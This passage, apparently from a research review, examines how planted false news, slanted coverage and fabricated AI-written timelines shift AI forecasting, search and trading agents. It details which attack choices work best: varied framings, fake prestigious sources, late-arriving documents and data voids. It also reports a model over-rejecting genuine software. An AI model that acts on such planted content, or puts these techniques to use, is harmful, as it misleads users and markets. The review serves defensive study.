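The searches also cover different aspects of the question. To predict a share price, one agent might look for the company's earnings, another for news about its competitors, and a third for interest rates. The first search might miss a planted story about a competitor, but the second could find it. Searching this thoroughly helps these systems find obscure but important news, but it also makes them more likely to find the planted article.

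Their exposure figures are the share of runs in which at least one of the system's agents found the article. If each of ten agents independently had a 19% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.81<sup>10</sup>, or 88%. An exposure of 88% could therefore mean that, on average, only about two agents in ten read the article.

The agents search the same archive about the same question, so when one finds the article, the others probably often do too. For a given exposure, more agents on average have therefore read it than if each agent found it independently. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor saw the article in 78% of runs.

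### From exposure to reversal

The rate at which the whole attack reverses opposed forecasts depends on exposure, on what happens when the model reads the article, and on the floor, which is the rate at which forecasts reverse by chance when it doesn't:

end-to-end reversal = exposure × reversal when read + (1 − exposure) × floor

For the hybrid search on stock questions, exposure was 0.148. The forecasts reversed 76% of the time when the search found the article and 20% of the time when it didn't:

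0.148 × 0.76 + 0.852 × 0.20 = 0.28

With the false article, 28% of opposed forecasts reversed, but 20% would have reversed anyway, so the article added only about 8 percentage points. An attacker who saw only the 28% might overestimate the article's effect.

The formula also works well on market questions, where the floor is about 5%. If we use the forced-context rates for reversal when read, it predicts 16% for sports, 32% for politics and 27% for economic releases. Zhang and Stadie measured 16%, 31% and 30%. The full end-to-end results were:

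| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hybrid search | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

On political questions, the larger systems were at least twice as easy to manipulate as a single search. On stocks, the AIA Forecaster and the single search had the same reversal rate, but most of the single search's reversals happened by chance. The AIA Forecaster read the false article in most runs, and it averages ten forecasts, which should make chance reversals rarer, so the attack probably caused a larger share of its reversals.

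The formula fails for the Grok system on stocks. With 90% exposure and a forced-context rate of 93%, it predicts that about 85% of opposed forecasts would reverse, but Zhang and Stadie measured only 41%. This is probably because some of the eight runs missed the article when the system searched for itself, and their forecasts pulled the average away from the article's claim. In the forced-context test, every run received the article at the top of its first search results.

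In one example from the paper, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4% over five days. After the researchers added an article about an invented government fine, one run that read it forecast a fall of 3.5%.

If two of the eight runs find the article and forecast a 3.5% fall, while the other six forecast a 1.4% rise, the average is still a rise of about 0.2%. If three find it, the average becomes a fall of about 0.4%. Averaging therefore protects the forecast only when very few runs find the article. In the actual attack, seven of the eight runs forecast a fall, and the average was a fall of 2.4%.

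*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between reading false news and acting on it. In its Bitcoin trading simulation, 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false, but only 27% of its decisions changed. The attacker was more powerful than one who can only publish, because it learned from the agent's earlier decisions and could alter the agent's instructions.

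The false items in that simulation were real news with small changes, which may explain part of the gap. In Zhang and Stadie's forced-context tests, distorted articles reversed 32% of opposed forecasts, while wholly invented ones reversed 74%.

### Copies and new angles

Zhang and Stadie tested whether an attacker gains more from repeating a story or from framing it in different ways. They first added as many as eight reworded versions of the same article. Then, on a smaller set of questions, they compared four articles that shared a framing with four that presented the invented event as a story about earnings, a competitor, share prices or the wider economy.

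| Articles in the archive | Exposure | End-to-end reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (75 questions) | 21% | 28% |
| 8 rewordings | 28% | 29% |
| 1 (44 questions) | 25% | 26% |
| 4 with the same framing | 25% | 25% |
| 4 with different framings | 59% | 42% |

Rewordings of an article mostly compete with each other for the same place in the same search results, while articles with different framings appear in different searches. The attacker varies the articles, much as the AIA Forecaster varies its queries. The new versions shared no more words with the question than the original did, so better keyword matching doesn't explain the improvement. The rise in exposure is large, but 44 questions are too few to be confident about the rise in reversal.

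Lu and Zhang's additional articles strengthened the attack partly because they used eight editorial angles instead of being plain copies. Their search returned enough articles for several planted ones to enter the same context. Because the search already found most planted articles, additional ones mainly increased the amount of false evidence the model read.

Two studies disagree about whether putting more planted articles in a model's context reverses more forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's tests of small models, it did. Zhang and Stadie tested 83 stock questions on which their models had made confident forecasts that the planted articles contradicted. Three planted articles reversed 76% of those forecasts, the same share as one article.

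Repetition may influence small models more than large ones, although it influenced all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Alternatively, a single article at the top of a five-passage context may already have nearly all the influence it can have. Running both designs on the same models would help decide between these explanations.

### From an archive to the live web

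Neither pair of researchers posted anything false online, so neither tested the full route from a website to a forecast. Lu and Zhang point out that a crawler may miss a planted article or collect it too late. If the article had a 50% chance of entering the search index in time, the hybrid search's exposure would fall from 14.8% to 7.4%. The end-to-end reversal rate would then be about 24%, only 4 percentage points above the floor.

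A commercial search engine may rank an unfamiliar website below established ones, whereas the hybrid search scored passages only on how well they matched the query. The rebuilt systems also lack some of the originals' tools. The rebuilt Grok system searched only the archive, not the web or X. Its 90% exposure was measured with persistent searching in a very small archive, and the real system's exposure could be much lower.

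In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) came closer to live conditions by letting AI research agents send real queries to the web. They changed the text of some results before the agents received them, so the public never saw the false material. The agents answered 176 questions on 11 topics, such as investment advice and antivirus software.

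Although the agents wrote many different queries, they kept finding the same pages, often from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia that anyone can add to. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Text added to a single popular page reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs on its topic. Zhang and colleagues also measure separately how often agents read the added text and how it affects them once they have read it. The agents never recommended the promoted product unless they had read the added text.

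These agents made recommendations, not forecasts, and the researchers chose pages that the agents' searches had already returned, an advantage that a new article on an unknown website would lack. But the experiment shows that sending many queries to the live web doesn't guarantee a wide range of sources. If a forecasting system reads forums or social media, an attacker might reach more of its runs by commenting on a popular page than by publishing a new article.

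## What manipulated forecasts cost: scores against outcomes and simulated trading

A planted article that reverses a forecast doesn't always make it less accurate, because the original forecast may have been wrong. To measure the harm from an attack, researchers have compared attacked forecasts with what later happened and have let AI agents trade on false news in simulations.

### How an attack can leave average accuracy unchanged

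Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts from their forced-context test with the actual price movements. The forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without a planted article and 52% of the time with one, a difference small enough to be chance. That average combines two large changes in opposite directions:

| Direction the planted article argued for | Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article |
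|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The last figure is the weighted average of the two above it:

(87 × 14.9% + 96 × 86.0%) ÷ 183 = 52.2%

The attacker's hit rate, the share of planted directions that came true, was 52.5% (96 of 183). The attacker had chosen each direction before anyone knew the outcome, and the forecaster had become about as accurate as the attacker. The forecaster's errors grew by only 0.27 percentage points, on returns of a few percent.

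The result depends on the attacker's hit rate, *h*. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, accuracy under attack is 0.149 × (1 − *h*) + 0.860 × *h*.

| Attacker's hit rate | Accuracy without the articles | Accuracy with the articles |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 29% |
| 40% | 48% | 43% |
| 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 80% | 47% | 72% |

The two accuracies are equal at a hit rate of about 47%, so an attacker who picked directions at random would barely change average accuracy. But an attacker who wants to trade against misled users has a reason to push forecasts away from the truth, and would probably push them in the wrong direction more often than the right one, which should lower average accuracy.

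Zhang and Stadie conclude that accuracy isn't a useful measure of harm under this attack. That is true of their stock questions, but partly because those questions were so hard that the forecaster was right only 48% of the time and had no accuracy to lose.

Suppose instead that a forecaster is right on 80% of questions, and that a planted article reverses 75% of the forecasts that oppose it and leaves 95% of those that agree with it unchanged. When the planted direction is wrong, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 21%. When it is right, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 91%. If the planted direction is right half the time, accuracy averages 56%, so the attack lowers it by 24 percentage points.

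A real attacker would also target only a few questions, whereas the researchers attacked all of them. If someone attacked one question in 100 and always promoted the wrong outcome, a fall of 36 points on those questions would lower overall accuracy by only 0.36 points. Chance alone can easily move accuracy on 1,000 questions by two or three points.

The same pattern appeared on questions that Zhang and Stadie didn't write, which came from ForecastBench and covered 37 stocks. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the planted direction was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right, so average accuracy only went from 55% to 56%.

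### Why Brier scores can get worse or better

Lu and Zhang did find a large change in the average. Their Brier scores with five added articles per question were (lower is better):

| Forecaster | No added articles | Neutral | Arguing for yes | Arguing for no | Arguing against the original forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Qwen | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.451 | 0.217 | 0.346 |
| Cautious Qwen | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.432 | 0.177 | 0.372 |
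| Hermes | 0.226 | 0.252 | 0.367 | – | – |

The cautious forecaster's score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372 when the articles argued against its original forecasts. Neutral articles raised it to 0.227, so the additional text alone might account for a little under a quarter of that increase. But when all the articles argued for "no", both Qwen forecasters' scores improved, and the basic one's fell from 0.250 to 0.217.

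The improvement comes from the choice of questions, because only 15% of them resolved yes. Articles that always argue for no therefore have a hit rate of 85%, and articles that always argue for yes have a hit rate of 15%. If a forecaster gave every question the same probability *p*, its Brier score would be (*p* − 0.15)² + 0.1275, so any push towards 0.15 would improve it. The basic forecaster's average forecast was 0.49, which the articles arguing for no lowered by 0.097 and those arguing for yes raised by 0.215:

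- no attack: (0.49 − 0.15)² + 0.1275 = 0.243
- arguing for no: (0.393 − 0.15)² + 0.1275 = 0.187
- arguing for yes: (0.705 − 0.15)² + 0.1275 = 0.436

These are close to the measured scores, although the real forecasts varied from question to question. The original forecasts were much too high. Someone who answered 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of the three forecasters, though nobody could have known in advance to choose exactly 15%.

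The same reasoning explains the doubled score. The cautious forecaster's average forecast was 0.39, so arguing against it probably meant arguing for yes on most questions, and most questions resolved no.

The articles arguing for no could do harm even though they improved the average score. They reversed 62% of the basic forecaster's forecasts that had favoured yes. In the simplified calculation, the score on questions that resolved no improves from 0.240 to 0.154, but the score on those that resolved yes worsens from 0.260 to 0.368. An insurer that uses forecasts to prepare for rare disasters would be worse off, because it mainly needs good forecasts of the events that happen.

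Each measure can therefore reveal some kinds of damage and miss others:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Forecasts on the wrong side more often than before | Gains and losses that cancel, and shifts that don't change the side |
| Accuracy split by the planted direction | Forecasts that follow the attacker | Attacks on a live system, where nobody knows which articles are false |
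| Average Brier score | Probabilities that have moved away from the outcomes | An attack that argues for the more common outcome |
| Change from the forecast without the article | How far the article moved the forecast | Whether the move made the forecast worse |

An operator can calculate the first three measures only after the outcomes are known. The last doesn't require an outcome, so an operator who suspects an article can remove it and rerun the question before anyone acts on the forecast.

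### Forecasts for next week and next month

On the ForecastBench stock questions, planted articles reversed fewer 30-day forecasts than 7-day ones in every system. Zhang and Stadie tested Claude Sonnet 5 separately with a single search, and its reversal rate also fell, from 72% at 7 days to 48% at 30 days.

These rates are uncertain because they come from only 37 stocks. The 95% ranges for the single search overlap (60–84% at 7 days and 40–67% at 30), and only the Grok system's ranges are clearly separate. But the rate fell in every comparison, so the effect is probably weaker at 30 days. Zhang and Stadie didn't test why, but one likely reason is that other events have more time to affect a share price over a month, so a single report should matter less.

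Someone using a 30-day forecast also has more time to discover that a report was false and change their plans than someone who trades on a forecast within minutes, so automated trading is a natural place to look for losses.

### Trading agents that improvise and agents that follow a procedure

A trading agent reads prices and news, decides what to buy or sell, and can place the orders itself. Retail brokers have begun to offer these agents. Robinhood, for example, lets customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*).

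*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of agent by replaying one October of trading in about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100. An adaptive agent decides which tools to use and when, while a procedural agent always goes through the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000. The researchers replaced the news and social media posts about selected companies with invented crises and breakthroughs, but left the historical prices unchanged.

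In the table, maximum drawdown is the account's largest fall in value from a peak, and the last column shows the largest share of the account that the agent put into one stock.

| Agent and news | Return for the month | Maximum drawdown | Largest single position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no news | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, genuine news | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
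| Procedural, false news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |

The adaptive agent earned about $580 with genuine news, $391 with no news, and $263 with false news. The attack therefore cost it about $317 and left it with less profit than it would have made without news. Even with genuine news, the agent put up to 80% of its money into one stock, and this concentration accounted for much of its exposure to false news.

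Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.8% return as close to its normal performance and conclude that the fixed procedure partly protected it. But in their other experiments, the same type of agent returned only 0.9% and 1.0% without an attack, so it seems to have earned more than usual with false news. They report no run of this agent with genuine news, which would be needed to show how the false news affected its return.

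There is better evidence that the procedure limited the agent's risk. The agent's largest position under attack was 19% of the account, within the range of its runs without an attack. However, the agent kept most of its money in cash, which limits losses from false news under any procedure. It invested only about 27% on average, compared with 69% for the adaptive agent under the same attack.

A fixed procedure can also be a weakness. When the researchers altered the procedural agent's record of its holdings, it kept selling shares it didn't have and lost 61% of its money. An attacker who can only publish articles couldn't alter that record, because doing so requires access to the system.

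The results cover a single month, and the researchers give no uncertainty range for the returns. The attacker could also do more than publish false stories, because those stories replaced the genuine news about the chosen companies, including any reports that might have contradicted them.

### Does the event matter more than the technique?

Wang and Saxena measured how often a short false report changes a trading decision. Their main agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which reads the price data and news for one of 15 American stocks and chooses to buy, sell or hold. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. When they repeated the decision 150 times without the false report, it never changed, so the successes are unlikely to be due to chance.

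False information changed 62% of decisions, whereas text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14%. The researchers grouped the false reports by the technique they used, and in a separate test by the type of event they invented. The rows below show how much success varied in each grouping:

| Grouping | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five techniques | 51% (vague claims about sentiment) | 79% (one concrete false fact) |
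| Seven types of event | 26% (vague claims about sentiment) | 67% (regulatory and legal news) |
| Four regulatory events | 29% (an SEC investigation) | 87% (an export-control rumour) |
| Fifteen stocks | 34% (Microsoft) | 87% (Amazon) |

Wang and Saxena conclude that the type of event predicts success better than the technique does. The evidence for this is weak. Without vague claims about sentiment, the range across event types shrinks to 46–67%, which is narrower than the range across techniques. The two tests also used different reports and trading days, and their groupings overlap because a concrete false fact is itself an invented event. Both tests suggest, however, that agents react more to a specific event than to general talk about a company's momentum or sentiment about the company.

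False good news also changed more decisions than false bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, and one of weak earnings changed 22%. The researchers think this happened because most agents owned no shares, so they could buy on good news but often had nothing to sell on bad news.

In one example, a false report of a chief executive's arrest changed every decision, but removing either its named source or its urgent language reduced the rate to zero. Each wording was tested five times on a single stock. Wang and Saxena contrast this with Lu and Zhang's finding that the publisher's name made no difference, and suggest that sources influence trading agents but not forecasters. A simpler explanation may be that the trading agent received the report itself, including its source, while Lu and Zhang's forecaster received summaries that may have left the source out.

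In the main test, the researchers labelled the false report as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When they removed the label and placed the report first among ordinary headlines, the model changed its decision in 46% of runs. Tests with labelled reports can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

More capable models offered only partial protection. On the five attacks the researchers repeated, GPT-4o-mini changed 65% of its decisions, GPT-4o 44% and GPT-5 45%. These models are older than those Zhang and Stadie tested.

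### Teams of agents

Wang and Saxena also tested three ways of dividing the decision among several agents, each ending with the same trader. The comparison covered eight stocks and one report for each technique:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |
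| Three analysts debate, then the trader decides | 74% |

All three teams follow a fixed sequence, but only two resisted the attack, so following one isn't enough to resist it. In those two, one agent reviewed the others' work and gave the trader a more cautious summary. In the third, which used a debate, the analysts came to agree on the false story, and the trader treated their agreement as evidence.

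The 9% is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test how the team reacts to genuine news of an equally dramatic event. A team that ignored every sudden report would also do well in this test, but it would miss real opportunities. On ordinary news, the tested team traded as often as the single agent, but both traded on only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to rule out excessive caution.

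### What the changed decisions cost

A trade changed by a false report can still make money. Wang and Saxena ran their single agent for two months on six stocks, with $10,000 in cash and able to borrow $10,000 more. One false report made little difference, and the accounts ended slightly higher on average, by $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news.

Repeated false reports had larger effects. A campaign of good news left the average account $1,309 richer than without the attack, mainly because of a $4,904 gain on the chipmaker Micron. The median gain was $746. A campaign of bad news cost accounts $309 on average. As with the stock forecasts, the result depended on whether the stock moved in the direction the attacker promoted, and most of these stocks rose during the two months. The good-news campaign still made the accounts riskier, increasing the maximum drawdown by an average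 of 7.9 percentage points.

Other simulations are hard to compare with this one. According to Wang and Saxena, *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that altered a single day of headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text. It targeted a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's rating of the news. In the worst result across nine rating models, the attack lowered the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. Hidden text also exploits a different weakness from an ordinary false report.

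In Wang and Saxena's test, 62% of decisions changed, which is also far above the 27% in Liu and colleagues' Bitcoin simulation, *AutoRedTrader*. Wang and Saxena put each report directly into the agent's news, whereas the Bitcoin agent retrieved its own, so the gap doesn't show that stock-trading agents are easier to mislead. Neither percentage measures money lost.

### What the simulations leave out

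The simulations by Yan and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena replay historical prices, so neither the false reports nor the agents' orders can move the market. The simulated losses may therefore be too small. Avon's shares rose 20% after the fake takeover bid, and an agent that bought at the peak and sold after the price returned to normal would have lost a sixth of its investment. In a replay, it would have bought at the ordinary price. Yan and colleagues also left out trading fees.

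Many agents may react to the same report at once. Each false report of good news led Wang and Saxena's agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power, so 1,000 similar agents would place about $16 million in orders. Nobody knows how many agents read the same news, or how many it would take to cause a crash like the one in 2013. That year, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account briefly erased an estimated $136 billion from the S&P 500.

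Limits on position size would reduce the losses. If an agent has 77% of its money in one stock, as the adaptive agent did at its peak under attack, a 10% fall in that stock costs it 7.7% of the account. With a limit of 5% per stock, the same fall costs 0.5%. A cautious trading policy can also help. When Wang and Saxena switched their agent from an aggressive setting to a conservative one, the attacks' average success rate on five stocks fell from 70% to 28%. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on the two it had planned to buy.

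Neither simulation includes human review, or other traders and journalists who might expose the false story. A person who had to approve each trade might call the company or look for a second report. Wang and Saxena mixed as many as 240 ordinary headlines into the news for three stocks, and their strongest false report still changed every decision, but none of those headlines contradicted it. In their two-month simulation, the agent decided after the market closed and its order went through at the next opening. A company would often have time to publish a denial overnight, but the denial would help only if the agent checked the news again before the market opened.

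## Observations of live search tools and market feeds

The archive experiments and trading simulations kept false reports off the open web, but journalists and auditors have tested live tools. Most of these tools are chatbots and search assistants. They usually answer questions about past events, but they search the same web as AI forecasting systems.

### An invented article that spread within a day

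In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. He spent 20 minutes on it and made up a South Dakota championship and some of the competitors. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), which summarises his BBC report, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, and only Anthropic's Claude did not.

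Germain discussed the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. His website gets little traffic, so popularity doesn't explain the result. He had also invented traffic officers who were talented hula-hoopers, and when his interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview returned two of their names.

The hot-dog claim probably spread so easily because no genuine source covered the subject. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had the advantage because the BBC and a couple of blogs had repeated it by then, although the BBC article said it was false. If he's right, debunking a claim can make it easier to find, which is a problem for any system that reads the claim but misses the correction.

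### The Pravda network audits

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. Sadeghi (2025) writes in *AI and Data Voids* that their purpose is to dominate search engines and influence AI models, not to reach human readers. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

NewsGuard's audit, reported by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, used 15 false claims that the network had spread. The analysts put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. That produced 450 answers. The percentages in the AI Incident Database copy of the report correspond to these counts:

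| Response | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 151 | 34% |
| Debunked it | 217 | 48% |
| Gave no substantive answer | 82 | 18% |

All ten chatbots repeated at least some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda articles directly, UNITED24 Media reported.

The 34% combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often the network would mislead a forecaster. A forecasting system would normally ask the neutral question, and a chatbot that writes propaganda on request hasn't necessarily been fooled. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

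The audit also does not show that the Pravda sites caused the errors. The sites mostly republish claims from Russian state media and other outlets, and a chatbot could find those claims elsewhere. When NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation from other sources.

A less alarming explanation for the citations is that chatbots may cite these sites mostly when they can find little else on the subject, which would make a shortage of reliable coverage the underlying problem. Sadeghi's own examples largely support this. Asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news organizations worldwide had covered, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. But several chatbots repeated the story of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor supposedly killed in a Russian strike in January 2025. Denmark's defence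 command said no such instructor existed, but almost nobody had written about a person of that name before the hoax. Microsoft researchers call such gaps in coverage data voids.

Languages with less news have more of these gaps. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group, which found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

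If this explanation is right, a large propaganda campaign is less dangerous on well-covered subjects than its size suggests. It also means that an attacker may need only one article if they choose a subject that nobody else has written about.

### Forecasting questions with little reliable coverage

Many forecasting questions fall into such gaps, as Lu and Zhang's question about a poker championship did. Other examples are whether a small company will win a contract, who will win a by-election in a Finnish town, and whether a deputy minister will resign. Questions about a large company's share price usually don't fall into these gaps.

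A well-covered subject can also have a gap in coverage for a few hours. If someone falsely reports that a famous chief executive has been arrested, the web will contain thousands of articles about the executive but none that address the false report until the company denies it.

Market prices may also give less protection on obscure questions, since Rasooly and Rozzi found some evidence that manipulated prices last longer in quiet markets.

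### Search agents that read manipulated results

Three groups of researchers have tested search agents under partly live conditions, and none put false material online. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues altered the results of live searches. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced up to three of the ten results with invented ones. Their agents searched the live web only when a later query fell outside the saved topics.

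In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted invented documents into the search results of two open-source research agents. They couldn't do this with Google's Gemini Deep Research, so they gave it the documents as files and left its web search on.

Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent recommended the attacker's product. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13% across 13 models. These figures assume the attacker has already got a page into the search results, so rates on the open web would be lower.

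The two most resistant models may not make good forecasters. In a separate test with no false pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected a genuine AI agent program or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. A forecaster that suspicious could also reject real news. GPT-5.4-mini followed the attacker in only 0.8% of cases, but it searched very little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it already knew. A model can choose antivirus software that way, but it needs recent information to predict next week's events.

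Apparent agreement between sources was more effective than hidden text. Pages with concealed instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, while a fake authority backed up by a review and a forum post succeeded in 37%. On Gemini 3 Flash, one invented page succeeded 39% of the time, two from apparently independent sources 55%, and three 77%. Repeating the same source made almost no difference.

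Zhu and colleagues got a different result with their open-source agents. One false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0% to 55%, and three documents raised it only to 61%. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 27% with one document and 54% with three. Extra documents therefore help an attacker against some systems, but one is often enough.

The apparent source also mattered. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents named a prestigious institution, compared with 8% when they named an obscure one. So despite Lu and Zhang's result, faking a respectable source may help an attacker, at least against systems that have access to the source's name.

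The timing of the false document had an even larger effect. Among the open-source agents, the average rate was about 41% when the document was there from the start and 86% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that finds a false claim early can still come across evidence against it. The higher rate for late documents is a concern for forecasting systems that run a last search to settle a disagreement, as the AIA Forecaster's supervisor does.

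The agents' models could recognise these documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. As in Zhang and Stadie's tests, models that could identify a false document when asked about it still relied on it while doing another task.

Having the truth available doesn't always help either. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents searched a closed collection where they could work out the right answer by combining several records. Adding one document that plainly stated a wrong answer cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16%. Genuine evidence about a future event is nearly always indirect in this way because nobody can yet report the outcome, but an attacker can claim that something decisive has already happened.

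### What researchers can see of commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues also ran their 176 questions through two commercial research agents without any manipulation. Sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, accounted for 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but three of the 748 citations by OpenAI's agent. Outsiders can see only the pages a closed system cites, so either agent may have read pages it did not cite.

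People are already trying to manipulate AI answers through forums. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements reported posts intended to influence AI answers and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack on 460 supplement questions. The agent read the altered text in about a fifth of runs and mentioned an invented compound in nearly half of those, so the compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

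Cryptocurrency investment is the closest of the 11 topics to trading, and it was one of the harder ones to attack. Even when the three open-source agents read the added text, they mentioned the attacker's invented investment in only 0% to 30% of reports. The samples are small, but agents may be more cautious about an unknown coin than about an unknown restaurant.

### Invented news on Polymarket

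A forecaster's sources can also contain false reports that nobody planted. Polymarket shows AI-written timelines of relevant news beneath many of its markets. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. The center found 353 web addresses that supposedly led to Associated Press stories, and the AP confirmed that none was authentic.

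According to one entry, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a 2028 presidential run, which she hadn't. According to another, a fundraising shortfall had cut her market price by 40%. Other entries had Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, losing his re-election bid in July 2025 and winning it that September.

The 353 addresses are few compared with 65,000 entries, but they cover only one news agency, and almost a third of the markets with timeline entries contained at least one of these addresses. The errors were concentrated in election markets.

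The timelines use these invented events to explain real price changes. A forecasting system that read one could verify that the price had fallen and take this as support for the false explanation. It isn't known whether any system reads the timelines. A system that opens a market's page for the price and rules might also collect the timelines, and a model summarising the page could drop the label marking them as experimental.

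Sometimes an AI error and deliberate propaganda combined. On 23 May 2026 a timeline credited the Financial Times with reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to a site in the Pravda propaganda network. That site had turned the newspaper's cautious report that the two sides were getting closer into a completed agreement. The Tow Center found more than a thousand citations of the network on Polymarket, dozens of them under another news organization's name.

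### Slanted news about the war in Ukraine

Genuine coverage can also mislead a forecaster if most of it leans the same way. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, using 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine. Sixty-five were about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy. The models predicted the market price up to seven days ahead.

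The researchers used ablation, which means changing one part of the input while keeping everything else the same. Each model answered the same question on the same date with different sets of information:

- price data only
- price data and a chart
- price data and English-language news
- all the English material, which also included the chart, a war map and traders' comments
- all of that plus Ukrainian military sources

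The difference between two sets of answers shows the effect of the added material. The English articles came from an archive of 16,457 pieces, so the study used real news but not live search.

The table shows how far the models' seven-day forecasts on territorial questions leaned towards capture, in percentage points relative to the later market price.

| Model | Lean with price data only | Change after all English material | Change after Ukrainian sources |
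|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

On average, the English material increased the lean from 2.0 points to 3.4. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini but not for Flash. The chart, map and traders' comments may account for some of the increase. The English material did not make forecasts worse on diplomatic questions, so the models weren't simply getting worse as they read more.

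Of the forecasts that the English material pushed towards capture, 64–72% were pushed in the wrong direction. Khandoga and colleagues ran a control with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data included the actual outcomes, and 72% of its shifts towards capture were also wrong. They conclude that the news coverage caused the errors, not the models' ignorance.

That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers compare the error rate with 50%, but only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in capture, so most prices eventually fell to zero. If prices failed to rise in 65% of the periods tested, upward adjustments made at random would also be wrong 65% of the time, regardless of the news or the model's knowledge. The increase in the models' lean is better evidence of slant, because it comes from comparing the same questions with and without the English material.

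An average shift of 1.4 points is small compared with the 13 points that a single planted article added in Lu and Zhang's test, but it is more than a quarter of the price of a 5-cent contract. Comparing the forecast with the market wouldn't remove the slant, because Polymarket's prices for Russian captures were themselves 3.5 points too high relative to the outcomes.

Slant is much harder to classify than fabrication. Someone can check whether a regulator fined a company, but coverage of the Russian advance can be slanted even if every article is accurate, because the slant comes from what reporters choose to cover and how they describe it. Removing any one article would change little. To call the whole collection slanted, a researcher has to compare it with a neutral standard, and here the main standard was a market price that leaned the same way.

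In 444 written explanations, the models discussed 60 times what would happen if Russia succeeded, and never what would happen if Ukraine did. That could reflect slanted coverage, or it could be because most of the questions asked whether Russia would advance. The Ukrainian sources aren't a neutral standard, because the researchers deliberately chose only Ukrainian perspectives. Adding them reduced the lean toward Russia but made two of the three models less accurate on diplomatic questions.

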